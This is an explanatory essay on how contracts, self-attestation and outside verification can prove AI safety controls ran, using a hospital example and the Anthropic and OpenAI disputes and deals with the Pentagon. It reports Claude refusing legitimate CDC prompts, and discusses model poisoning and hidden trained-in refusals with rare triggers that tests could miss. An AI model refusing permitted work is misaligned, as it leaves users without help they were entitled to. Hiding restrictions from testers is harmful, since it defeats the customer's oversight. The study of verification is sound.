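# Proving that AI safety controls ran: contracts, self-attestation and independent verification

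## What has to be proved, and what a contract can do

Companies that supply AI systems to hospitals, armed forces and security firms often promise that certain safety controls will operate while the system is in use. A safety control is a measure meant to prevent harmful or forbidden behaviour, such as a filter on the model's answers, a monitor, an access rule, or a requirement that a person approve what the system is about to do. The customer often promises in return to stay within certain uses. The model usually runs on machines that the supplier controls, while the customer's staff use it on the customer's own premises, so neither side can easily check whether the other is keeping its promise. If one side has doubts, it can turn to the contract and the courts, the other side's statements, or proof from an outside party.

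Take an invented case. A hospital licenses a model to answer its staff's questions about medicines, and the supplier agrees to run a filter that blocks dosing advice for children. One night the model gives a nurse a dangerous dose for a four-year-old. The hospital says the filter was off. The supplier says it was on. The only log sits on the supplier's servers, where the supplier's own engineers can edit it. (The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and its agreement with OpenAI raise similar problems, with more at stake.)

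"Off" and "on" are too crude to describe what the two sides may be arguing about. There are at least five claims, and they require different evidence.

- The control existed. The supplier had a filter of the agreed kind somewhere in its safety stack, meaning all the safety controls it runs around the model, taken together. Source code and design documents bear on this.
- The configuration was the agreed one. A filter has a version, a list of topics and a score above which it blocks. One with so high a threshold that it blocks almost nothing still exists.
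- The control ran on this request. It may have timed out, or an engineer may have switched it off during an outage, or the nurse's question may have come in by a route that nobody had connected to it.
- The control worked. Filters make mistakes, and this one may have run and let the answer through. Whether that is a breach depends on whether the supplier promised a filter or promised a certain success rate.
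- The customer kept to permitted uses. If the licence covered only the summarising of notes, the supplier will reply that the nurse should never have asked. The evidence on this point is mostly in the hospital's hands.

Proving one claim does much less to prove the next than one might hope. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI scribes (tools that draft clinical notes), found that assurances in vendor contracts reduce doubt about a product but cannot substitute for reliability in the individual encounter. The hospital's dispute is about one encounter. Some of the groundwork is easy, though. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault When AI Fails in Health Care*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello advises hospitals to record which model version and software package they have deployed, which would at least shorten the argument about configuration.

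### Two meanings of "attestation"

An attestation is a formal statement that something is true, meant for others to rely on. Anyone who acts on it, such as a customer, an insurer or a court, is a relying party. If the supplier's compliance officer states in a signed letter that the filter was on all month, that is self-attestation. Third-party attestation comes from a body that is neither the supplier nor the customer and that investigates before signing.

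Self-attestation has some value, because a supplier that signs a false statement may face a claim for misrepresentation, and the signature identifies a person to question. But if nobody can check the letter, a supplier can sign a false one as easily as a true one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Outside auditors also depend on the company for much of what they see. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. They add that a change to the system can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. Although an auditor's letter from March is decent evidence that the filter existed,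 it is weak evidence about whether the filter ran on a request in June.

Computer engineers use "attestation" in a different sense. Remote attestation is a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which program is running on a machine the reader cannot inspect. In outline, a key held in the hardware signs a hash, or short fingerprint, of the program. This involves no judgement about whether the program is good. So when a supplier advertises "attested guardrails" (software safety controls that check a model's inputs, outputs or actions while it is in use), the buyer should ask which sense the supplier means. Accountants may have reviewed the procedure for changing settings, or a chip may have signed a fingerprint. The accountants' report may cover a year of practice without examining the nurse's request. The fingerprint can identify a program exactly, but it doesn't show whether that program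 can recognise a dangerous dose. Neither the report nor the fingerprint shows whether the nurse was allowed to make the request.

### The tools of the contract and the court

A warranty is a promise that a statement is or will be true, such as that the filter will check every answer. The hospital can claim damages if the statement proves false. An audit right lets the hospital, or someone it appoints, inspect the supplier's records or systems. An indemnity obliges one side to cover the other's losses from a named kind of event, such as a lawsuit by the child's parents. A liability cap sets the most a party will have to pay. The usual cap, according to lawyers writing in the National Law Review, is the fees under the agreement times some multiplier. A termination right lets the hospital end the contract.

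Advice to health systems now goes well beyond these basics. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that they negotiate for version histories, audit logs, reviews by qualified independent people, and the practical means to pause a tool or return to an earlier version. The exact wording of these terms matters. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), a law firm's guide to such contracts, lists audit rights alongside the retention and deletion of patient data, and an audit right drafted for that purpose might not cover a filter's settings. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out that a contract can divide up tasks, information and liability, but cannot change the legal role that the Act gives a company based on the facts.

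If the hospital sues, it gains powers that it never had as a customer. The court can order the supplier to hand over documents (called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States). According to the London law firm Bindmans (2024), an English court can order this even before a claim begins if the claimant needs a document to plead the case, but only against a likely party to it. Courts can also order disclosure from third parties, which here might include the cloud company that hosts the model. The supplier's engineers have to answer questions under oath, and each side can call experts. Courts also punish the destruction of evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a judge finds that a party failed to preserve electronic records in order to deprive its opponent of them, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to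 that party, or can enter judgment against it. The rule covers only records that the party should have preserved because litigation was under way or expected. It doesn't cover a log that the supplier never kept or, usually, one that the system overwrote after thirty days, before anyone had complained.

### The case that this is enough

There is a good argument that none of this needs a supplement. Commercial courts routinely decide disputes about hidden conduct, largely from documents that people wrote before they expected a dispute. HCR Law's *The VAR Review* attributes the English courts' preference for documents to the fallibility of memory. A supplier that had switched off its filter could not hide this just by editing one log, because it would also need to keep the fact out of its engineers' chat messages, its change tickets, its bills and its cloud host's records, and then find several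 employees willing to commit perjury.

Expert evidence can still be useful when the two experts contradict each other. *Dueling Experts* models a trial in which each expert presents sound evidence if it helps their side and manufactures bad evidence if it does not. The experts always disagree, but any sound evidence available always reaches the judge. Economists have also shown that parties can often do without a court that knows the facts. According to *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (1994), a buyer and a seller can typically achieve efficient investment and a sensible sharing of risk if their first contract sets who holds the bargaining power in a later renegotiation and what happens if it fails.

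Probably the best argument is that the parties can avoid the question of whether the filter ran if the supplier agrees to pay for any injury from a wrong dose either way. The hospital then has to prove only the injury and its cause, and the supplier, which knows best what the filter does, has its own reasons to keep it running.

Few AI vendors promise in their contracts that a product will perform as its documentation describes. The nearest thing to a survey of business contracts is Olga Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which compares AI vendors' terms with those for ordinary online software, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Only 17% of the AI contracts included this warranty, against 42% of the ordinary ones. A customer could rely on it if a safety filter were missing, provided the documentation mentioned the filter. Only 17% of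 the AI contracts committed the vendor to comply with all applicable laws, against 36% of the ordinary ones, and 88% capped the vendor's liability, against 81%. A third of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual-property claims, but that would not help a hospital whose patient was injured. Mack does not report how many AI contracts were in the sample, so the percentages should be treated as rough.

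Consumer terms promise less. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. All six disclaimed warranties, gave no assurance of performance, stability or accuracy, and let the provider change the service without notice. The study left out enterprise contracts, and a hospital with some bargaining power could well get better terms. Mello thinks hospitals are in a strong position at present because so many vendors want to sell to them. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from the contract software seller ThoughtRiver, lists audit rights among the clauses that are becoming standard and accuracy warranties among those still contested. If that is right, suppliers are more willing to accept audits than to guarantee accuracy.

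Even when a supplier gives an indemnity, its conditions tend to raise the question of proof again. *Contracting around AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the protection may depend on the customer following the product instructions exactly, and that customers may themselves have to indemnify the vendor for uses that break its policies. The hospital is then arguing about whether its use was permitted. The supplier may also be unable to pay. *AI Insurance Gap*, an analysis by the law firm Honigman, describes insurers limiting or excluding cover for AI losses in 2025 and 2026, and a small supplier's uninsured indemnity may be worth very little when a hospital needs it.

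### What the parties know and what a court can verify

Many promises are easy to check. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a parent, who can generally tell whether a child has brushed its teeth. It contrasts this with arms control, where information is incomplete, sensitive and often deliberately obscured, and places AI closer to arms control. Economists describe this difficulty by distinguishing observable facts, which the parties can see, from verifiable facts, which they can establish in court.

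*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) models two firms whose managers have the same information, including what each has invested in their joint business. They still cannot write a contract that depends on the investment, because it is not verifiable "to third parties, such as the courts". The owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open about its use, a power Grossman and Hart call the residual rights of control. On that reasoning, if the hospital's contract does not specify who may raise the filter's threshold on a busy night, the supplier may, because it owns the servers.

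A year earlier, Hart and Moore (1985), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had examined how written messages could help with this. In their model, a court can tell whether a sale took place and how much the buyer paid, but not why a sale fell through. It can also read letters the two sides exchanged, which nobody can forge. With ordinary post, however, the recipient can deny that a letter came. A clause penalising the buyer for failing to write would therefore be useless, because the seller could hide the letter and claim the penalty. The parties can then choose little more than the default prices that apply if no messages pass between them. Hart and Moore next supposed that the messages were telegrams and that a wholly honest telegraph company kept copies. The best contract turned out to be very different, although the buyer and seller knew no more than before and the only change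 was that an outsider kept the record. The hospital is worse off than the users of ordinary post, because its supplier can rewrite the records as well as lose them.

The hospital is also worse off because it doesn't know whether the filter ran, whereas these models and the renegotiation result of 1994 assume that both sides know what happened. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) describes a closer case, in which only one party knows the outcome unless somebody pays for an audit. Townsend showed that the payment must be a flat sum wherever there is no audit, because otherwise the informed party would always report whichever outcome cost it least. A contract without any means of checking therefore cannot make the supplier pay more for the months in which the filter was off. The check need not happen every time, since random audits can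 do better than a fixed rule about when to audit. However, Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, which may not hold if the auditor relies on a log that can be edited.

In *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, Bull and Watson (2004) start from the point that a court acts on the evidence the parties present, which may differ widely from what happened. They call a document "cheap" if a party could produce it whatever the facts. A debtor can find a friend to testify to a payment that was never made, but a cancelled cheque is hard evidence because it exists only if the debtor paid. In their model, only hard evidence can make the court's award depend on what happened. The supplier's log is cheap evidence as long as its engineers can write "filter on" into it at will.

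It also matters who holds the document. Suppose the hospital is to receive more when the filter was off. Bull and Watson's main theorem implies that this is possible only if the hospital has evidence that exists only when the filter was off, or the supplier has evidence that exists only when it was on. An error report that reads "filter disabled" is useless if only the supplier has it, because the supplier will withhold it. But the supplier can usefully hold a receipt that the system can issue only when the filter has run, since the contract can require the supplier to pay unless it produces one.

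Disclosure sometimes solves the problem of the error report, but a judge who does not know what happened cannot tell a supplier that is hiding a report from one that never had one. Bull and Watson make an exception for classes of document that the court knows must always exist. A contract could aim for that by requiring a record of every request, so that a missing record would itself be evidence. Their argument also makes *Dueling Experts* less reassuring, because the judge there gets whatever sound evidence is available, and there may be none. Sanchirico and Triantis (2008) are more pessimistic still, arguing in *Evidentiary Arbitrage* that fabricated and suppressed evidence often fools courts.

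In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) treat this as part of drafting the contract. Whoever writes it must also design the evidence that would prove a breach, and bear the cost of doing so. They add that a party usually cannot establish breach just by showing a loss, so harm to the child, for example, does not prove that the filter was off.

### When a damages clause deters

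Some illustrative numbers show how much hangs on proof. Suppose that by skipping the filter the supplier saves $500,000 in computing costs and lost speed, and that the contract sets damages at $10 million. The chance that the hospital ever discovers the omission is 0.2. If it does, there is some further chance that it can prove the breach in court. The first probability concerns what the customer can observe and the second what the court can verify. The supplier's expected penalty is the product:

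chance of discovery × chance of proof × damages

With a 0.1 chance of proof, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $200,000. The supplier comes out $300,000 ahead by skipping the filter, so the clause does not deter it. With a 0.9 chance of proof, the expected penalty is $1.8 million, which is enough to deter it. The break-even chance of proof is 0.25. The hospital could instead ask for higher damages without improving the evidence, but with a 0.1 chance of proof it would need more than $25 million, and a liability cap could rule that out. If the supplier's liability is capped at $2 million, the expected penalty is $400,000 even when proof is certain, so the supplier still gains by skipping the filter.

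The calculation leaves out legal fees, regulators and the supplier's reputation, so real suppliers are more careful than it predicts. But reputation restrains the supplier less than it might seem to, because other customers would have to believe the hospital, and they are no better able than the judge to check whether the filter ran.

The calculation also assumes that a supplier that ran the filter never loses in court. Suppose instead that harmful answers lead to a lawsuit with probability 0.2 whether or not the filter ran, and that the judge, who has only an editable log as evidence, finds for the hospital half the time in either case. The supplier then expects to pay $1 million in damages whether or not it runs the filter. Skipping the filter still saves $500,000, and doubling the damages would not change that. Deterrence depends on how much more likely a supplier is to lose if it skipped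 the filter than if it ran it. To make that difference, the judge needs evidence that would have been different if the filter had been off.

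## Anthropic and the Pentagon: could the supplier alter the model?

In the invented hospital case, the supplier ran the machines and the customer suspected it of switching something off. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a similar suspicion about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, although Claude ran inside secure government systems rather than on the supplier's machines. Pentagon officials said that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic swore that it had no means of doing so. Two federal courts have ruled on what followed, a month apart and with opposite results.

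### How the dispute developed

Judge Rita Lin set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with both restrictions in force, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

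That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

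The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. His lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for that ban. After the announcement, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic received its notice of designation later that day.

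Hegseth had made two designations, under laws that define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 procurement law, covers similar acts by "any person", and its list ends with "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic had to challenge the Section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March it filed one case there and another in California. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to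 the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

### The "kill switch" declarations

Michael's memo made claims about both what Anthropic could do and what it would do. He wrote that the company could disable Claude, or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. In his view, the Pentagon would then be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

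Anthropic answered the first claim with declarations, which are written statements under penalty of perjury. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit on 22 April, quotes them. They state that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to change or stop a running model. They also state that a deployed model is static, meaning that it does not change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot send it undisclosed changes or directly see how the Pentagon uses it. Judge Lin's order adds detail from the declaration of Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He said that Claude models don't receive updates as ordinary software does. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

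All of this is self-attestation, but it is better evidence than a compliance officer's letter because the government, Anthropic's opponent in the case, could have contradicted it. If Anthropic's engineers had been connecting to classified systems, the Pentagon or its contractors ought to have had records of the connections. Michael said in his own declaration that the Pentagon was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and Judge Lin noted that the government's lawyers never claimed the audit had found any. Their silence makes Anthropic's declarations more believable, but it isn't conclusive, because an agency may not want to reveal how it monitors a classified network or may not have looked very hard.

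The government's account of the danger also changed. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Later, in the California summary judgment papers, government lawyers wrote that access to a running model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The government now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliver a new version with a hidden flaw or restriction.

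Part of the older claim remained in the Washington case. According to Anthropic's brief, Michael listed in a declaration ways the company could affect its models even after delivery. One concern was access by Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give them that access, and that they would work for the Pentagon under its supervision.

### Reports of classifiers and engineers

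*A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post by the blogger thezvi from the week after the designation, is hard to reconcile with all this. It draws on public and private sources to describe a safety stack around Claude Gov. The stack included classifiers as well as the refusals trained into the model. These classifiers were separate programs that examined requests and could refuse them or flag them for later analysis. According to the post, Anthropic also had engineers working alongside the customer who could monitor queries. Thezvi warns that some private sources may have been wrong or lying.

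Differences in wording may explain some of the conflict. The court record confirms that Claude Gov had a monitoring safeguard that gave each prompt a risk score, but according to Ramasamy, Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not block anything. The declarations also say that Anthropic cannot "operate or access" any classifiers once a model is in use, which does not rule out classifiers that someone else operates. Anthropic's lawyers denied that the engineers would have access independently of the Pentagon, but did not deny that some might have access.

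The accounts still directly contradict each other on whether a classifier could refuse a request and whether anyone at Anthropic could read the queries. The blogger's sources may have been describing an earlier arrangement or a different platform from the one Ramasamy had in mind, or they may have been mistaken. The sworn statements deserve more weight than unnamed sources, particularly as the government did not rebut them in California, but nobody independent of the two sides has published an inspection of the deployment. thezvi also could not establish whether the contract guaranteed Anthropic's safety stack and its engineers' role or whether the Pentagon merely tolerated them.

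### What neither side could see

Even if the declarations are entirely true, the Pentagon had a real problem. A model that nobody can alter after delivery may still refuse certain requests because its maker trained it to, and those refusals remain as long as the model is unchanged. Anthropic told the court that it could influence the Pentagon's use of its models only before deployment, which is when training happens.

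The Pentagon tested each model with prompts resembling its planned uses. Such tests are good at finding common refusals but less good at finding rare ones. A thousand randomly chosen prompts would probably miss a refusal that occurs once in every ten thousand requests, and a supplier that wanted to hide a restriction could make the trigger rarer still. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but the Pentagon could not have proved that Claude, or any other large model, had no such restriction.

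The one episode of unwanted refusals came in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other contractors to fix this. Judge Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the fix. But the episode shows that safeguards designed for the public can obstruct a legitimate government user.

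Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was respecting the two restrictions, which it had risked $200 million to keep. Judge Lin described them as "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it could not see into the classified systems, but this also meant that it could not have detected a breach and had to rely on the Pentagon's word.

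A supplier in that position can do little except ask. An Anthropic executive spoke to a software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. In his memo, Michael treated this as a sign of hostility and as Anthropic's leadership questioning a use that the contract plainly allowed. It is unclear from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The conversation might have been unnecessary if the two sides had agreed to have someone they both trusted report on use.

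### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. (A judge can grant summary judgment without a trial when no important fact is genuinely disputed.) She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also held that the designation did not satisfy section 3252 and was arbitrary. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

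Judge Lin had little to decide about what Anthropic could do, because the government's lawyers produced no evidence that the company could interfere with a deployed model, and she took them to have conceded the point. She used Ramasamy's declaration as background and said that her conclusion under section 3252 did not depend on it. The government's lawyers had themselves relied on his description of the testing.

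She gave two answers to the fear that Anthropic might poison future models. First, the Pentagon faced no emergency, because it decides when to install a new model. Second, the government had offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a vulnerability that Anthropic had introduced. This second finding reflects only the evidence before her and does not show that the tests would catch a well-hidden flaw. She added that many defence software vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update undetected, and that Claude was no riskier than its competitors in this respect.

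The government's remaining argument, about what Anthropic would do, rested on distrust, and Judge Lin found no articulable reason to expect sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat. Michael had called a deal "very close" two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive areas. Judge Lin also pointed out that the risk memo followed Hegseth's public order by one business day, and that the man negotiating the contract wrote it, although Pentagon regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

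Anthropic's lawyers argued more simply in Washington that a company intending to sabotage the military would have signed whatever the Pentagon wanted and kept quiet. This is persuasive against the charge of secret sabotage, but much less so against the worry on which the D.C. Circuit based its decision, that Anthropic would openly build its own limits into the model.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

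On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 as requiring no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the central passage, in which the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions. But Anthropic admits that it encodes restrictions that stop Claude from doing things it wants to prevent. The majority considered this manipulation of the product's design and held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear more of it.

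Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority concluded Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment. Whether Anthropic had a kill switch therefore hardly mattered, and it could have lost even if it had proved every statement in its declarations.

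The majority looked to Anthropic's past conduct for evidence of what it might do. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, mentions two examples: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, presumably the CDC, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use. If the second refers to the executive's remark to the contractor, the majority read that remark far less charitably than Judge Lin did. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and were willing to resolve legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They accepted that lives might be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

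The majority has a point about risk, since an officer whose software stops in the middle of an operation is no better off if the supplier had good motives. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in this case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk whether or not it intends sabotage. But this is true of many vendors. The National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills. On the majority's reading, the government could call that company a supply chain risk too.

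Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on roughly this ground. The words before "otherwise manipulate" describe sabotage and malice, so she would have limited the phrase to similar subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith if officials disliked it.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which requires an adversary. Neither court found that Anthropic could shut down a deployed model or that it had acted with malice. They disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first and about why Hegseth acted. Judge Lin thought he was retaliating for public criticism, while the majority thought he acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term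 and would have done the same without the publicity.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before all the court's active judges. Its lawyers argued in the petition that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one covering practically every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November and recorded no petition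 to the Supreme Court. For now, the section 4713 designation stands, and Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation.

### What outside attestation could have settled

Comparing fingerprints of the model's files can show whether the running model was the one the Pentagon had tested. Someone takes one fingerprint when the tests finish and another later, from the running model. If they match, nobody has altered the model in between. The Pentagon and its contractors could have done much of this themselves, since they had the machines. An outside body would have been more useful to Anthropic, which had no way to demonstrate the match to a judge or the public.

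An outside inspector with the right security clearance could also have found out who had access by examining the accounts, the network connections and the settings of the monitoring safeguard. The inspector could then have reported whether any Anthropic employee could log in without the Pentagon's permission, whether any could read prompts or risk scores, and whether a classifier could block a request. These answers could have been published without describing any operations, and they would have resolved most of the conflict between the declarations and the blogger's sources.

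Such a report would have been most valuable before 2 March. Judge Lin believed that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked. But the D.C. Circuit majority treated the lack of a hearing as harmless error because, in its view, a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If that is right, an inspector's report probably wouldn't have changed it either.

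Compliance with the two restrictions is harder to verify. If the records were complete, a cleared inspector could see how the Pentagon had used Claude, but would also need to know what counted as a breach. thezvi points out that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. By his account, in the last days of negotiation the Pentagon insisted on the right to analyse large amounts of public and third-party data about Americans, and Anthropic refused. An inspector might establish that analysts had run Claude over purchased location records, but the two sides had failed to agree on a definition that would settle whether this was surveillance.

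Attestation would have done little to reveal restrictions trained into the model. A matching fingerprint shows that the Pentagon is running the model it tested. That model could still contain refusals the tests missed. Outside evaluators might well find some of them, but they could not certify that none remained.

No one can attest to a model that Anthropic has not yet trained. An outsider could confirm that no new version enters the system without the Pentagon's approval, but the Pentagon already controlled that. It still feared having to choose between an ageing model and a new one with limits it disliked. A contract can partly address this. According to thezvi, both sides believed that Anthropic would have breached an "all lawful uses" clause by building in refusals of lawful requests. This connects the Pentagon's demand to its fear more clearly than Anthropic's lawyers allowed when they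 argued that the clause would do nothing to stop a saboteur. But the Pentagon could have enforced the clause only after discovering a refusal.

The parties originally disagreed about which uses to allow and who should decide. Anthropic thought a supplier could decline to sell a product for purposes it considered unsafe. Hegseth thought no company should have a veto over lawful military operations. Both could have accepted everything in an inspector's report and still disagreed. Legislators could decide the question, but as Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes, companies and officials have been deciding it in contract negotiations.

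## OpenAI and the Pentagon: a safety system checked by its own supplier

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to thezvi, the talks had begun only two days earlier. OpenAI said it had secured the two limits Anthropic wanted, plus a third. It planned to enforce them by running the safety stack itself and watching for forbidden uses, whereas Anthropic had sworn that it could neither see nor alter Claude once the Pentagon was using it.

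### The agreement and its amendment

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post of 28 February, sets out three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The models run only in cloud data centres, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, including classifiers that it can update. Engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", though OpenAI does not explain what that involves. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms.

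OpenAI published only a few paragraphs of the contract. Those paragraphs let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". The limit on autonomous weapons applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that this would still have let the Pentagon use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers.

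After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to Emil Michael, and on 2 March OpenAI announced two more sentences. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with purchased personal data. The two sides had not formally signed this wording when Axios reported it. OpenAI added that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement, but it published no clause to that effect. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that he did not believe there was one. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

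### What OpenAI can verify

OpenAI says this architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". OpenAI is independent of the Pentagon, so one party to the contract would be checking the other, which is more than Anthropic could do. But OpenAI also designs the classifiers, earns money from the contract and decides what to do when a classifier flags something, so its check falls short of third-party attestation. Any public statement by OpenAI that the safety stack works is self-attestation.

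OpenAI can check most reliably where the model runs, because it knows whether it has handed over a copy for use on a drone. OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need such a copy. But a model in a data centre can send instructions over a network, and thezvi reports that Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because any such use would be in the cloud anyway.

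What the Pentagon does with the model is harder to check. A classifier can score requests and answers for signs of a forbidden use, but it has no access to the orders behind a request and cannot track an answer that an analyst copies into another system. Much of this also did not exist yet in early March. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) described the technical systems as ones OpenAI "plans to build". OpenAI's July and August statements on its national security work did not report what any classifier had found.

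Those later statements are also more modest. In its July principles for national security work, OpenAI says that it is "not a government oversight body" and that in highly sensitive settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited". OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), from August, adds that the company does not oversee the government and should not. This is hard to reconcile with the February claim. A supplier can enforce most contracts without supervising the state, but this one permits all lawful purposes, so to decide whether the Pentagon has broken it, OpenAI will often have to decide whether the Pentagon has broken the law.

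It has also become less clear what OpenAI would be verifying. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which introduced the July principles, repeats the flat ban on directing autonomous weapons. But the principles would allow a system to select and engage targets if people had authorised it appropriately and set limits on, for example, the type of target, the area and the duration. A drone that picks its own targets inside an area chosen by an officer seems to violate the ban but could satisfy the principles. OpenAI considers the two consistent, but an inspector would need to know which one to apply.

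### Who can check OpenAI

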